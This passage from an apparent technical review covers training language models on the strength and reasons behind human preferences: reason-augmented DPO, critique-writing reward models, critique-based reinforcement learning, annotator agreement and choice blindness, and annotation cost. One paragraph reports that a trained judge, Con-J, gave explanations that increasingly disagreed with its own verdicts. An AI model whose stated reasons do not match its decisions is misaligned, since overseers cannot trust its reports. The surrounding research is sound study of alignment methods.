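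The Bradley-Terry baseline used the same prompts and responses, so the gain does not come from better examples. It could come from the human feedback, the yes-or-no format, or how DeepSeek interpreted the feedback. Three volunteers checked 126 extracted principles, and their majority verdict agreed with the extraction in 88.9% of cases, which suggests that the principles mostly matched what people had written. A comparison with a version trained on feedback written by DeepSeek would show how much the human feedback contributed.

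### A DPO term for writing the reason

Just and colleagues keep the whole text of the reason and train the policy to produce it. For a pair with reason $R$, their loss is

$$-\log\sigma(g)\;-\;\gamma\,\log\pi_\theta(R\mid x,\;y_c\succ y_r)$$

where $g$ is the reward gap implied by DPO's log-ratios and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the reason. The first term is ordinary DPO. For the second, the policy sees the prompt, both responses and which one won, and training raises the probability it gives to the recorded explanation.

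The choice of $\gamma$ matters because the second term sums the loss over every token in the reason. If a reason has 50 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, the reason contributes a loss of 34.7 before weighting, compared with 0.69 for the preference at the start of training.

The experiments used up to 12,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback, and models of up to 8 billion parameters. In the main runs, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters wrote the reasons and was then trained on them. GPT-4o judged the answers. On Orca, a model trained with ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to win 60% of comparisons with the starting model. With reasons, 3,000 pairs were enough, and the win rate eventually passed 66%. Models trained with reasons also beat those trained without them in more than 60% of direct comparisons on both datasets.

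Mistral had no information about the annotators beyond the labels, so the gain must come from easier learning or from information it already had. Just and colleagues found that general reasons, which mention qualities such as clarity and conciseness, helped sooner than detailed reasons about the particular responses. They suggest that general reasons transfer more easily between examples. Reasons from two other small models also worked, though each model did slightly better with its own.

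On Orca, training with reasons also produced answers less than a fifth as long as the DPO model's. Just and colleagues attribute such reductions to reasons that mention conciseness. This would be a real correction, because the preferred responses in Orca are shorter on average than the rejected ones. But the extra term also trains the policy to write explanations in Mistral's own style, which might by itself keep DPO from drifting into long answers. Accuracy on trivia questions rose only slightly, from 34.9% to 35.7% on Orca and from 31.5% to 33.1% on UltraFeedback.

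To check whether the content of the reasons mattered, the researchers kept the pairs and labels but shuffled the detailed reasons so that each one went with a different pair. The model trained on these won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the original reasons. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the general reasons, the model won 10% of comparisons and lost 87%.

These results show that bad reasons do harm, but they don't measure how much good reasons help. If shuffling the reasons had only removed useful information, the model should have performed about as well as ordinary DPO, which loses to training with reasons by a much smaller margin. The win rate below 1% suggests that learning to write irrelevant explanations damaged the model. A better control would use harmless text of the same length and style that doesn't explain why the response won.

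### Reward models that write before they score

The next group of methods trains a reward model to write a critique and then judge. People rarely supply the critiques. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, a study of image generation, recover them from ordinary preference data in three steps:

1. A large model sees the request, two images and the human label, and writes a critique that explains the label. It covers up to four aspects, such as faithfulness to the request, and scores each from 1 to 4.
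2. The same model sees the images and the critique without the label. If it cannot work out which image won, the developers discard the critique. About 72% survive.
3. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters trains to write the surviving critiques and verdicts without seeing the label.

The justification is a lower bound on the probability of the label $L$, given the request and images $x$:

$$\ln P_\theta(L\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim q}\big[\ln P_\theta(L\mid x,R)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(R\mid x,L)\,\big\|\,P_\theta(R\mid x)\big)$$

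Here $q$ is the large model, which sees the label when it writes critiques $R$, and $P_\theta$ is the small model. The first term is high when critiques predict labels, and the filter in step 2 raises it. The second term measures how much the small model's critiques differ from the large model's, and step 3 reduces it.

This bound does not depend on the annotator's actual reason, so a critique that praises an image's lighting is as good as one that praises its composition if both favor the image the annotator chose. The filter may also discard the most interesting cases, since a critique can fail when the large model cannot convincingly explain a surprising human choice.

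The training data consisted of 30,000 pairs for image editing and 50,000 for generating images from text. As a baseline, the researchers trained the same small model on the same amount of data, but with critiques the large model wrote without the label as an anchor. On one test of editing preferences, the model trained on anchored critiques agreed with people 80.1% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the baseline. On a test of image generation, it agreed with people 64.2% of the time, compared with 57.4% for the baseline and 59.4% for the small model with no extra training.

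That comparison shows the value of the human labels, because the baseline's critiques contain none, but it doesn't show the value of writing critiques. Testing that would require training the same small model on the same 80,000 labels to output only a score. The paper's model usually beats existing scalar reward models, including some trained on 10 to 20 times as much data, but those models differ from it in other ways too. With an older base model of 7 billion parameters, the paper's model scored 66.4% on a test of image generation, while one scalar model scored 67.9%.

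Wang and colleagues also used the critiques' scores as rewards to train image generators. The table gives the overall results on UniGenBench++, a test of how well images match their descriptions.

| Reward used in training | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 60.97 | 78.36 |
| Scalar reward model | 60.12 | 75.61 |
| Large model as judge, without preference training | 66.53 | 80.17 |
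| RationalRewards | 70.34 | 82.60 |

For FLUX.1-dev, the large judge could produce well over half of the improvement without any training on these preference labels. Much of the benefit of critiques can therefore come from the knowledge of the model that writes them. In this setup, the image generator receives only the scores derived from the critique, not its text.

The team also tried improving images without further training the generator. The reward model criticized a finished image and rewrote the request, and the generator made a new image from the rewritten request. On one editing benchmark, this raised the original FLUX editor's score from 3.52 to 4.01, compared with 3.84 after reinforcement learning. On another, reinforcement learning scored slightly higher, with 7.37 against 7.23.

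A model's written critique may not explain the verdict that follows it. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) trained a text judge called Con-J on preference data and had GPT-4o assess its explanations. The explanations became more accurate with training, but as the judge got better at predicting preferences, its verdicts and explanations agreed less. The researchers suspect this happened because the preference data supervised only the verdict. Accuracy on preference labels won't reveal this problem, so a developer who wants correct explanations has to check them too.

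### Rewritten responses as targets

Earlier work used feedback more directly. A person explained what was wrong with a response, a language model rewrote the response accordingly, and the original model trained on the rewrite. For the drug question, the feedback might be "This user takes warfarin, so warn them about bleeding." The model would then learn to give the corrected answer to the original question without any feedback in the prompt. If $y_1$ is the rewritten response, the loss is $-\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)$.

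In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) first tested whether models could follow feedback at all. They gave GPT-3 models of different sizes a sentence with up to ten offensive words and told them to remove up to three specific ones. Only the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded more than a negligible share of the time. Models have since become better at following feedback, which helps explain why training on it has become more attractive.

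*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) developed the approach further. Tayal and colleagues describe this early work as using the critique to produce the revision, then leaving the critique out of training. The model learns what a better answer looks like, but not which of the changes the person requested. If the revision also made the answer longer, training rewards the length along with the warning. Later methods include the critique in the training context, so the model can learn how a particular criticism leads to a particular correction.

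The method also discards revisions that don't improve on the original answer, so they have no effect on the model.

### Reinforcement learning from critiques

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, remove that limitation. The model answers a question, a judge criticizes the answer, and the model tries again with the critique in view. Training then adjusts how the model answers the original question, because users want a good answer on the first try. Leaving out technical details, the loss for a second attempt $y_1$ is

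$$-\big(r(x,y_1)-b\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)$$

where $r$ is the reward for the answer and $b$ is the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose two of eight first attempts are correct, so $b=0.25$. A correct second attempt has a weight of 0.75, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer without help. An incorrect one has a weight of −0.25, and training makes it less likely.

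Comparing the second attempts with the first avoids a problem with the usual choice for $b$, the average reward of the second attempts. If critiques help so much that 95% of second attempts succeed, all eight will be correct about two thirds of the time. Every reward then equals the average, so all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from eight correct answers.

The paper's other method trains the model to predict the critique the judge will write about an answer. This provides a detailed training signal even when every attempt fails. A model trained this way can also criticize and revise its own answers when no judge is available.

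Song and colleagues tested both methods on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. They report that both consistently outperformed strong baselines, including standard reinforcement learning from rewards alone. They also found that simply rewarding the model over the whole conversation improved its second attempts but did little for its first ones. The results suggest that critiques help a model learn more from each attempt, particularly on hard tasks. Because the critiques came from a model, the experiments don't show whether human critiques would teach it more about what people value.

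### Human and machine reasons on the same labels

A direct test of what annotators' reasons add would train four models on the same prompts, responses and labels, giving one model human reasons, another machine-written reasons, a third shuffled reasons and the fourth none. No published experiment on preference training seems to include all four versions, though existing comparisons each cover part of the test.

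| Work | Who wrote the reasons | Versions compared |
|---|---|---|
| Nayak and colleagues | People | Tags or no tags |
| Kazantzidis and colleagues | People | Different weights for the same kinds of reason |
| *RLBFF* | People, condensed by a model | Principles or preference labels |
| Just and colleagues | Models | Original, shuffled, reversed or no reasons |
| *RationalRewards* | A model | Written with or without the human label |

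The closest comparison of human and machine reasons comes from question answering. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), people examined explanations for 120 questions and found that machine-written ones supplied background knowledge less often than human ones. Performance still rose as the share of training questions with machine-written explanations increased from 5% to 30%, much as it had with human explanations. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the gap in background knowledge may have closed. The questions also had correct answers, which a model can give as well as a person can, but a model may be less able to give an annotator's reason for preferring one invitation to another.

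Researchers could run the missing experiment on NVIDIA's data, because people have both written feedback on these responses and compared them. Testing how well a reward model predicts which response won might not be enough, because machine-written reasons might help with that as much as human-written ones. The difference should appear in new cases, where the annotator's actual reason affects which behaviour they want.

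### When the critique is wrong

If a critic objects that the drug warning is alarmist and says the response should give the usual dose instead, a method that trains on rewritten responses would teach the dangerous advice unless something else rejects the rewrite. How well a critique-based method works therefore depends on the critic as well as on the training. Tayal and colleagues note that self-correction gets worse when the critic misses the same kinds of errors as the model it criticizes, and that models trained as critics do better than a single model used for both answering and criticizing.

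Kazantzidis and colleagues measured how many wrong answers their method could tolerate. When they changed 60% of the answers for pairs in which both clips were safe, the car drove only slightly worse. Errors were far more damaging in pairs with an unsafe clip. The car still mostly kept off the grass with up to about 10% of these answers wrong, but the method failed beyond 15%. Giving some reasons more weight also increases the effect of any mistakes in them.

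Song and colleagues' self-distillation method has a safeguard against bad critiques because it bases the reward on the answer, not the critique. If a bad critique leads to an incorrect second attempt, that attempt gets a negative weight and training discourages it. Their critique-prediction method lacks this safeguard because it trains the model to reproduce the judge's text whether or not the judge is right.

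The safeguard works well for mathematics, where checking the answer can show whether the critique helped. For the invitation, the reward would have to come from a person or from a reward model trained on people's preferences. If that reward model has learned to favour lively openings, it may give a high score to the line that the annotator criticised as an insult.

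## Whether people report strength and reasons reliably

Training on strength or reasons relies on annotators reporting them consistently. If the same person marks the drug warning "much better" one day and "slightly better" the next, part of the extra detail is noise. Researchers test consistency by having several annotators judge the same pair, or one annotator judge it twice, and comparing the answers.

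### Measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label, and it depends heavily on how ties are counted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), a study of systems that generate research ideas, human annotators did not contradict each other in 90.0% of cases but gave exactly the same label in only 44.0%. In most of the mismatches, one annotator marked a tie and the other chose a winner. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a similar gap from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, in which people agreed about 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them.

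Annotators would sometimes agree even if they answered at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matches, and $p_e$ is the share that chance would produce if both annotators used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Plain kappa treats every mismatch alike, so researchers often use a quadratic-weighted version for graded labels:

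$$\kappa_w=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two annotators' labels for the same pair, and $D_e$ is the average after matching their labels at random.

In the example below, negative numbers favour the first response and positive numbers the second. A 1 stands for "slightly better", a 2 for "better" and a 3 for "much better".

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Pair 5 | Pair 6 |
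|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 3 | 3 | 2 | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| Annotator B | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Squared difference | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The two annotators always agree on direction, so kappa for direction is 1. They never choose the same strength, and kappa for the six levels is −0.06. Weighted kappa is nevertheless 0.79 ($D_o = 2$, $D_e = 9.33$), which looks like strong agreement.

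Agreement on direction alone can produce a high weighted kappa. Suppose two annotators always prefer the same response but pick one of the three strengths at random. Their weighted kappa would be about 0.86, or 0.77 if the calculation treats the two "slightly better" levels as one step apart instead of two. A value in this range is therefore weak evidence that people agree about strength.

### Strength labels in NVIDIA's datasets

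For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five annotators judged each pair on the six levels in the example. Their raw labels had a weighted kappa of 0.489, which the developers call moderate. The developers kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than 2 points. This removed 10% of pairs and raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

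Much of this rise comes from the selection itself. Among five labels, at least three must favour the same response, and three labels on the same side never span more than 2 points. Three labels will therefore always pass the filter, even if all five annotators answer at random. With only three random labels per pair, the filter would discard 72% of the pairs, and the rest would have a weighted kappa of about 0.83, calculated as in the table. NVIDIA's annotators did better than random, since only 10% of their pairs failed the filter. But the raw value of 0.489 is a better guide to how reliably one person reports strength.

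The remaining annotators agreed on which response was better in roughly 78% of the HelpSteer2 pairs that passed the filter. This can be calculated because three labels within 2 points of each other can favour different responses only if all three are "slightly better", in which case their average rounds to zero. The average rounded to zero in 22% of the pairs.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the same filter to a dataset more than four times as large and reported a weighted kappa of 0.890. They attributed this to strict recruitment and quality control as well as the filter. According to counts in Khorasani and colleagues, only 5.6% of the training records averaged zero, which suggests that annotators agreed on direction much more than in HelpSteer2.

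Khorasani and colleagues also tested whether strength predicts what another annotator will choose. They held out one annotator's label for a HelpSteer3 pair, kept the case only if the other annotators agreed with each other on which response they preferred, and checked whether the held-out annotator preferred it too.

| Average strength of the other labels | Held-out labels | Agreement on direction |
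|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

According to the audit, stronger judgments predict more reproducible directions, as long as the other annotators agree. However, the developers' filter guarantees the two perfect scores. If the other labels average more than 1.5, at least one of them is a 2 or a 3, and any opposing label would be at least 3 points away from it. The developers would already have removed that label or the whole pair. Repeating the audit on the unfiltered labels would test this conclusion properly.

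*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoids this problem by having people repeat their judgments. After three days, ten people preferred the same response again in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They were more consistent on "much better" preferences, as one would expect if strength carries information, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

### Checks on stated prices

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 prices from five annotators and checked their quality in three ways. They first divided each annotator's prices by their standard deviation and pooled the results. The pooled distribution had a single peak and thin tails, which they take as a sign that combining the annotators caused no serious problems. But the division gives every annotator the same spread, so the pooled curve could look smooth even if one annotator was pricing importance and another confidence.

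They also compared a randomly picked high-priced improvement with a randomly picked low-priced one, and found the high-priced one much more important. This is reassuring, but it is only one comparison.

In the last check, the error in predicting held-out prices was 56% lower, but this may be partly due to scale, because the two-way model's gaps were not in units of price. The share of price variation that a model can predict from the texts would be easier to interpret.

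None of these checks compares two people's prices for the same improvement, or one person's prices on different days. The annotators also paid nothing, and people often state higher sums when they don't have to pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. Dividing by the standard deviation would remove the error if every price were double what it should be, but not if annotators exaggerated more for improvements that sound worthy, such as safety warnings, than for a livelier invitation.

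### When ratings and choices conflict

If people have a stable sense of how good each response is, they should choose the response they rate higher when comparing two directly. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this in *Peering Through Preferences*. They collected ratings of individual responses on a scale of 1 to 7 and, separately, choices between the same responses, with "equal" as an option. They then converted the ratings into choices and compared these with the direct choices for 500 pairs judged by people.

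The two formats gave the same result in only 40.6% of cases. In 45.0%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and only 14.2% were outright reversals. Bansal and colleagues describe both kinds of disagreement, about 60% of cases, as an inconsistency problem.

Even this disagreement may have little to do with the format. Bansal and colleagues measured how well people agreed with each other on choices alone, giving half credit if only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the ratings against the choices in the same way gives 63.1%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first compares one annotator with the combined answer of three others, but they suggest that switching formats caused little more disagreement than switching annotators.

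Results after training provide better evidence that the format matters. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with those of a reference model, the choice-trained reward model improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained one by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the choice-trained model improved it by 4.3 points and the rating-trained one by 5. Training on choices had an advantage only when the evaluation also used choices.

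In HelpSteer2, ratings and preferences matched much more closely, with a correlation of 0.90. The annotators rated both responses just before comparing them, so they may have kept their answers consistent on purpose. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Comparisons can therefore reveal differences that a five-point rating misses, which fits Shah and colleagues' finding that direct comparisons are usually less noisy than scores.

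### What a strength label measures

Even perfectly repeatable labels may not measure importance, which a developer needs to know to make trade-offs between prompts. "Much better" can mean that the difference matters a great deal, that the annotator is very sure, or that the annotator tends to use strong words. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that their audit cannot distinguish a large difference in value from one that is large only relative to the noise.

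A developer could separate importance from confidence with pairs on which the two diverge:

| Improvement | Importance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a warning about a dangerous drug combination | High | High |
| Corrects a dose that is probably wrong but hard to verify | High | Low |
| Fixes an obvious spelling mistake | Low | High |
| Replaces one opening line with a slightly livelier one | Low | Low |

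Annotators who report importance would grade the dose higher than the spelling, while those who report confidence would grade the spelling higher. The developer could also ask annotators separately how sure they are. If strength still predicts which of two improvements people would choose to make after accounting for their stated confidence, it contains information about importance.

Personal habits in using the scale are easier to detect. If everyone judges a shared set of pairs, an annotator who marks 40% of them "much better" is using the scale differently from one who marks 10%. The developer can adjust for this, for example by learning separate thresholds for each annotator. Without shared pairs, the difference could also come from the material each annotator judged.

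In HelpSteer3, differences in reported preference strength may partly reflect how annotators were trained. Labels for general, science and coding prompts cluster around "better" in either direction, while labels for multilingual prompts cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendor for the first three groups may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments. They also note that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, making the responses closer in quality. If the vendor is the cause, a reward model that uses the grades as margins would learn larger gaps for code than for multilingual prompts only because different companies hired the annotators. Having each vendor label a sample of the other's pairs would test whether the vendor is the cause.

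### Explaining one's own choices

Doubts about stated reasons come mainly from psychology. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reviews the classic experiments and repeats one of them with preference annotation. In the oldest, which Nisbett and Wilson published in 1977, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. They explained their choices by citing differences that did not exist, and nobody mentioned position.

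In a 2005 study by Johansson, Hall and colleagues, participants picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers call this choice blindness. In later work on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

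Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and gave each 20 pairs of chatbot responses from an early Anthropic dataset. After some choices, Wu showed the selected response on a new page and asked why it was better. For four of the 20 pairs, Wu showed the rejected response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%), and 39 of the 50 reported none.

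From a pair of answers about why people call Lucifer the "morning star", one participant chose the answer that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page displayed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this answer for its specific and accurate information.

Some justifications matched the response on the page, others matched the original choice, and the rest were too vague to match either. Justifications written after unreported swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write, so a developer could not identify them by length or speed.

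The 91% figure probably overstates how many people were unaware. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that the response was not the one they had chosen, and a paid worker may take a mismatch for a technical fault and carry on. Overall, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who reported none during the task but described them in a questionnaire afterwards. The page also hid the other response, which an ordinary annotation form could keep visible. The pairs may often have been close, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. People might notice much sooner if the page showed the dangerous drug advice as their choice instead of the warning.

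The experiment therefore shows that annotators can write a convincing reason for a preference they do not hold, but not how often they do so when nobody has changed their answer.

Asking for reasons can also change the choice itself. In a 1991 study by Wilson and Schooler, *Thinking Too Much*, students tasted five strawberry jams that experts had ranked. The ratings of students who simply tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. One interpretation is that people give too much weight to qualities that are easy to put into words. The appeal of a birthday invitation, like that of a jam's texture, is partly hard to describe, so the same might happen there. For a drug question, writing down reasons might instead make an annotator check the facts.

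HelpSteer2 provides limited evidence on whether human reasons help in practice. It trained one judge model to write the annotators' justifications before its verdict and another on the verdicts alone. The first scored 88.1 on RewardBench and the second scored 90.0. The first model may have scored lower because the annotators' reasons were inaccurate or because learning to write them was difficult.

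### When an untrue reason is still a good standard

The stockings experiment partly supports Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' reply that a reason can be useful even if it did not cause the choice. Better fabric is a sensible reason to recommend a pair of stockings, even if people actually chose the pair because it was furthest to the right. If the aim is a model that acts on defensible grounds, it should not learn to choose by position.

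But the reason was also false of the stockings, since none had better fabric than the others. Similarly, the participant who praised the wrong answer about Lucifer for its accuracy applied a good standard that the answer did not meet. A model trained on that justification could learn to value accuracy in general and also to regard this error as accurate.

A developer can use the reply by separating the two claims. The annotator supplies the standard, and another person or a fact-checking tool judges whether each response meets it. This works well for drug advice but is harder for the invitation, where "warm but not pushy" may be a standard that only the annotator can apply.

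The reply also doesn't apply when the developer wants to know which of eight differences decided a choice, because a defensible but untrue answer is then an error. The developer can test for such an error by changing the feature the annotator named. If an annotator says they chose a response for its warning about bleeding, but still prefers it after an editor removes the warning, something else was enough to decide the choice.

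### Training and checking annotators

Annotators can learn to answer the question the developer means to ask. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), using clips from a simple driving game. Each move subtracted 1 point, each coin added 1 and reaching the goal added 50. Someone comparing two clips might choose the one with more points, or the one with better decisions given where the car was heading. Training algorithms assume that people follow a particular rule, and learn the wrong rewards if people follow a different one.

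The researchers tried three ways to bring people closer to a chosen rule:

- **Showing the numbers.** People saw the quantities that the rule depends on, such as the points earned in each clip. They followed the rule closely, but a developer who could calculate these numbers would not need the annotators.
- **Training.** People learned the rule before they began, and again followed it closely. In a follow-up, people also had to apply their rule to a new domain, and those trained on one of the rules did not follow it there, perhaps because the task had become too tiring.
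- **Rewording the question.** This had a significant effect for some rules in some settings, but not for all of them.

By analogy, a developer could teach annotators that "much better" refers to the consequences for the user and not to how obvious the difference is. There is less evidence that this would work for text, where nobody can check conformity directly because the true rewards are unknown. The problem with new domains also matters here, because chatbot prompts cover thousands of subjects. Training also makes labels more uniform whether or not the lesson reflects what annotators believe. That suits a developer who wants annotators to apply a policy, but not one who wants to learn the annotators' own values.

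Calibration items are pairs for which the developer already knows the right answer or has agreed on the strength of the preference. A simple kind shows the same response twice. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and gave identical pairs the top score in 46 of 48 judgments. Identical pairs catch careless annotators, but checking how annotators use a strength scale also requires pairs with slight and strong differences.

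Researchers can measure how stable a person's answers are by repeating items. In the same study, annotators saw some pairs again after a long delay and in reversed order, and no rating moved by more than one point. People may judge similarity more consistently than preference, given the 68% in the memory study. Reversing the order also helps detect position effects, which seem to be strongest for weak preferences. In HelpSteer2, annotators marked the second response "slightly better" in 18.5% of pairs and the first in 14.8%. For the stronger grades, the figures were 23.1% for the second and 21.7% for the first. The developers note that better models may have produced more of the second responses. Repeating pairs in the opposite order would test that explanation.

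*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends both repeating items across sessions and rewording them, since an answer that changes with the wording may have been made up on the spot. It warns that neither check can detect differences in how annotators interpret a term. One annotator may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Stated reasons are useful for detecting these differences, even if they are unreliable guides to individual choices, because an annotator who keeps writing about comfort is probably applying a different standard from one who keeps writing about facts.

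It is also unclear whether to exclude inconsistent annotators. Doing so changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts in the paper's analysis of harm ratings. Excluding them corrects the data if their answers were noise, but it removes their values from the data if they were torn between real considerations.

The simplest precaution against the jam effect is to record the choice before asking for the reason, so that the explanation cannot alter the label. However, a reason given afterwards is more likely to be a justification. For some tasks, Wu recommends having annotators state their criteria before they choose. The better order depends on which preference the developer wants. For taste in invitations, the developer may want the immediate reaction, so the reason should come second. For drug advice, a judgment that follows explicit criteria is better, even if it differs from the first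 impression. A developer who is unsure can randomly assign half of the annotators to each order and see whether the labels differ.

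## What finer feedback costs and how much it tells

An annotator could judge another pair in the time it takes to explain a choice, so a fixed budget buys fewer labels when each one is more detailed. A more detailed format is worth using only if it provides more information per hour than plain two-way labels.

### How precisely one label measures the reward gap

Fisher information is a standard measure of how precisely an observation pins down an unknown number, in this case the reward gap $g$. If $P_k(g)$ is the probability that an annotator chooses level $k$, the Fisher information in one label is

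$$I(g)=\sum_k \frac{\big(dP_k/dg\big)^2}{P_k}$$

A level contributes most to the information $I(g)$ when its probability changes quickly with the gap $g$. Information from separate labels adds up, so the best estimate of the gap from $n$ labels has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n\,I(g)}$.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator picks the better response with probability $s=\sigma(g)$. Both probabilities, $s$ and $1-s$, change at the rate $s(1-s)$, so a two-way label provides

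$$\frac{[s(1-s)]^2}{s}+\frac{[s(1-s)]^2}{1-s}=s(1-s)$$

The information that one choice gives about the gap between two responses falls from 0.250 at a gap of 0 to 0.105 at a gap of 2. Nearly everyone picks the better response whether the gap is 2 or 3, so the choice does little to distinguish those gaps.

Now suppose the form has four levels, on which either response can be slightly or much better. In the model behind the ordinal regression in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, annotators perceive the gap with some logistic noise and report the interval it falls in. With thresholds at −2, 0 and 2, a pair with a true gap of 2 gives these values:

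| Label for the better response | Probability | Change per unit of gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much worse | 0.018 | −0.018 | 0.0173 |
| Slightly worse | 0.101 | −0.087 | 0.0754 |
| Slightly better | 0.381 | −0.145 | 0.0552 |
| Much better | 0.500 | +0.250 | 0.1250 |

The contributions add up to 0.273. The same calculation at other gaps shows where a grade helps most.

| Gap | Two-way label | Four-level label | Two-way labels that one graded label is worth |
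|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.295 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.290 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.273 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.105 | 6.0 |

To estimate a gap of 2 with a standard error of 0.5, a developer would need about 38 two-way labels or 15 graded ones.

A finer scale, such as a slider or a price, adds little to a four-level scale unless the preference is very strong. If annotators reported the perceived gap as an exact number, with the same noise, each report would provide 1/3 unit of information at every gap. Four levels capture 89% of that on a near tie and 82% at a gap of 2, but only 32% at a gap of 4.

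These figures measure how precisely the size of the gap is known. At a gap of 2, the preferred response is already fairly clear, so a developer who only wants to identify it gains less than the table suggests. The extra precision matters when training has to trade off quality on one prompt against quality on another.

The calculation could also understate the value of a grade, because it assumes that two-way labels and grades measure the same quantity with the same noise. If importance differs from ease of detection, as Whitfill and Slocum argue, a grade might capture something that no number of two-way labels could.

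### When annotators use different thresholds

The gain shrinks if annotators disagree about what "much better" means. Suppose half of them use outer thresholds of −1 and 1 and the other half −3 and 3. If the developer pools the labels without recording who gave them, a graded label at a gap of 2 is worth 1.8 two-way labels instead of 2.6. On a near tie, its value falls from 1.18 to 1.13. Recording each annotator's thresholds raises the value at a gap of 2 to about 2.2, without adding annotation time.

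Wrong thresholds cause larger errors than mixed ones. If everyone's outer thresholds are −1 and 1 but the training loss assumes −2 and 2, the estimate of a true gap of 2 settles at about 2.9, however many labels the developer collects. Two-way labels avoid this error because their only threshold is at zero. Learning the thresholds from the data also avoids it if they are stable.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tests the use of preference strength on real labels from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers marked each preference as slight or clear, which is close to the four-level form above. The method ranks comparisons by strength and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger reward gaps. It ranks comparisons only within groups where the strength signal should mean the same thing, such as one annotator's labels, so annotators don't need to share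 a threshold for calling a preference clear.

Using stated strength raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points over plain Bradley-Terry training, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the small gain to noise in the grades and an uneven mix of the two levels. The benchmark also scores whether responses are ranked correctly, not whether the gaps between them are correct, so it would miss part of any benefit. Still, the result is a reason not to base a budget on the ideal figures.

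### Measured times and prices

The only estimate of how much time stating a price adds comes from Whitfill and Slocum's annotators, who reported that each comparison took roughly 6% to 10% longer, though nobody timed them. A budget for 10,000 two-way labels would then buy between 9,100 and 9,400 labels with prices. If a four-level grade adds a similar amount of time, it is worth using even on near ties, where it needs to save only 10% of labels to offset that time and saves about 18% in the ideal case or 13% with mixed thresholds.

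Writing a critique takes about three times as long as making a comparison. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* reports times for experienced annotators from the company Surge AI, who worked on summaries of Reddit posts. On average, they took 61.5 seconds to compare two summaries, 182.5 seconds to write a critique of one, and 195.5 seconds to write an ideal summary. The averages exclude times under 20 seconds or over 7 minutes.

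Marking errors in the text takes even longer. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), workers highlighted irrelevant passages and false statements in answers to factual questions and noted missing information, which took about 6 minutes per question. The same workers also spent about 6 minutes per question giving ordinary preferences, but in that time they compared four answers with one another and produced six labels.

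| Feedback | Time | Comparisons possible in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a price (Whitfill and Slocum) | 6% to 10% more than a plain comparison | 1.06 to 1.10 |
| Critique of one summary (*Language Feedback at Scale*) | 182.5 s | 3.0 |
| Ideal summary (*Language Feedback at Scale*) | 195.5 s | 3.2 |
| Errors marked in one answer (Wu and colleagues) | about 6 min | 6 |

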